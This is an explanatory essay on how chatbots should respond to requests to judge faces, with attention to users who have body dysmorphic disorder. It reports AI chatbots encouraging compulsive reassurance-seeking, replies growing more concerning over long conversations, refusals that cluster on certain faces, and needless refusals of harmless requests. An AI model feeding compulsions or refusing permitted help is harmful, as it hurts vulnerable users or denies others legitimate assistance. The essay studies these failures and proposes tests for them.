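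A caveat can also draw attention to the body part it mentions. *Reality check* (Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, 2013) tracked the eye movements of 60 women looking at fashion advertisements. The women noticed the labels, and a label that named a body part directed their attention to it. A model that volunteers "the camera angle may exaggerate your nose" could do the same. It can instead say that close-up selfies distort faces, and discuss the nose only if the user has asked about it.

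So caveats can't make a harmful score safe. The model should probably first offer help without a number, which meets many users' needs and doesn't give anyone a score to remember. If an adult still wants an opinion and shows no sign of distress, a company could let the model give the calibrated estimate in words, without a midpoint.

### Signs that should change the reply

The reasons not to score teenagers' attractiveness apply equally to estimating it in words. OpenAI's principles for teenagers include "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults", which is a good reason for a model to decline in one sentence, without a lecture.

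**Repeated requests.** Someone who uploads five pictures and asks which is best for a profile is making an ordinary choice. Someone who uploads five pictures of the same nose, asking each time whether it looks big, is probably seeking reassurance. A self-help book on BDD from Hachette (2025) lists conversations that tend to keep the disorder going:

- repeatedly asking for reassurance that a flaw is less noticeable than the person fears
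- asking someone to check for changes
- asking someone to confirm that they can see the flaw
- asking someone to look at the flaw and discuss how to improve it
- repeatedly debating a cosmetic procedure

Helping without giving a score is still a problem when someone asks to discuss improvements, because a model that offers tips for making a nose look smaller is having that discussion. Healthy Male, an Australian health organisation, also lists hiding a feature with make-up, hair or clothing as a warning sign. So a model can suggest a haircut to someone who wants a change, but it shouldn't keep suggesting haircuts to someone who is desperate to cover their ears.

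When a user is distressed, the model should stop assessing the face and respond to the distress. "Be honest, is this a good photo?" and "be honest, I can't leave the house looking like this" need different replies, even if they come with the same picture. If the user mentions suicide or self-harm, getting them help comes before any rule about appearance.

An adult who asks how long it takes to recover from a nose operation should get a factual answer. The model should be more careful if the user is planning another operation after several disappointing ones, or expects surgery to fix their whole life. The BDD Foundation's *Supporting a Friend or Relative with BDD* advises families not to look up cosmetic surgery for someone with body dysmorphic disorder. A model should never suggest an operation.

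### What clinicians advise instead of reassurance

The BDD Foundation advises relatives to turn down requests for reassurance, checking or debate while continuing to give emotional support. It also tells them to explain that this is meant to help, not to punish, and they can point out how briefly the last reassurance worked. In the interview by Hastings, Emily Hemendinger, the clinician who declines to comment on her patients' looks, suggests saying "that sounds like a really hard thought to have" instead. This responds to the feeling without agreeing or disagreeing about the perceived flaw.

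A model could combine this advice by replying, "I'm not going to judge another photo, because the last few answers don't seem to have helped for long. It sounds as though this has been on your mind all evening. Is there someone you could talk to about it?" If the user keeps asking, the model could mention BDD and suggest a screening questionnaire. Healthy Male recommends one from the BDD Foundation and stresses that only a health professional can diagnose the condition.

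Some of the advice suits relatives better than chatbots. A family can agree with a therapist to reduce reassurance gradually, but a chatbot may have no information about the treatment. Hemendinger also suggests telling the person "I'm here for you", which is kind from a friend but could encourage someone to depend on a chatbot that is available all night.

A model that refuses to score people should also do so consistently. The BDD Foundation warns that giving in even once makes further requests more likely, and a user can get past an unreliable refusal by asking again. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one score (1 − 0.9^10).

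*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) found this kind of inconsistency in 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI. One person wrote that ChatGPT had stopped answering their requests for reassurance, while another said AI had encouraged their compulsions. Barkhuff, who has OCD, suggests that chatbots should stop answering a question someone keeps repeating and should pause conversations that have lasted for hours. But one poster said AI reassurance always ended their spiral of worry. The posts can't show whether that relief lasted or how common these experiences are. A pause would need an exception for people in crisis, who shouldn't lose access to help mid-conversation.

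### Testing the policy

A developer can begin by testing single requests. The test needs photographs that people have already rated, balanced by sex, age, ethnicity and attractiveness. The developer would send the model each photograph with several wordings of the request, such as "rate my face out of 10", "be brutally honest", "am I ugly?" and "is this good for a profile?". With 120 faces, six wordings and five repeats, the test would produce 3,600 replies. Because every face is paired with every wording, harsher wording for one group can't explain differences between groups.

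The developer should also check whether refusals depend on the face. In Grandas and colleagues' test, all ten of Claude's refusals were for the same three photographs. The researchers speculate that safety filters may discourage low scores more than high ones. If a model scores attractive people and refuses everyone else, users will soon work out that a refusal means the model finds the person unattractive.

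If the model gives ranges, the developer should count how many contain the average human rating. With 80% ranges for 102 faces, about 82 should. The developer should also do this count for each group, which is difficult when groups are small. The London photographs include about 13 Black faces. If only eight of their ranges contained the average rating, that would be 62%, but a perfectly calibrated model would do that badly or worse about one time in ten by chance.

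Testing a model on single requests can't show how it would respond to a user's twentieth selfie. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing longer conversations. One AI model plays a user with a particular vulnerability, the chatbot replies, and another model scores how concerning the replies are. The researchers ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, plus control conversations in which the simulated user was healthy. On average, the replies became more concerning as the conversations went on.

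To check the scores, 27 clinicians rated some of the same replies. The scoring model's ratings correlated at .49 with an individual clinician's, compared with .41 between two clinicians. So the automated scores were about as good as one clinician's opinion, though the clinicians didn't agree very closely with each other.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the first clearly concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also less concerning, even five turns on. For a rating policy, this suggests that the reply to a worried user's second or third selfie deserves particular attention.

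None of the simulated users had BDD. Those with OCD, the closest condition, got the least concerning replies, as did those who mainly wanted reassurance. Chatbots may handle these conversations well, or ten turns may be too few to reveal harm from replies that each look kind. Simulated users who wanted to depend emotionally on the chatbot got some of the most concerning replies, which supports the doubt about "I'm here for you".

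A test of how a model handles users with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) would need photographs and repeated sessions over several simulated days. Two simulated users could upload the same pictures in the same order, one to choose a profile photo and the other to check a feared flaw. Under a good policy, the model would help the first user throughout and stop judging the second user's face after a few requests.

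Finally, the developer should separately count needless refusals, such as declining to tell a blind user that their lipstick is smudged, and harmful answers, such as scoring a 14-year-old or suggesting surgery to someone who hadn't mentioned it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test requests are harmless and 100 come from simulated users whom a score would hurt. A model that scores everyone is right 90% of the time but gives a harmful answer to all 100 vulnerable users. Refusing everyone would avoid those harmful answers but produce 900 needless refusals.
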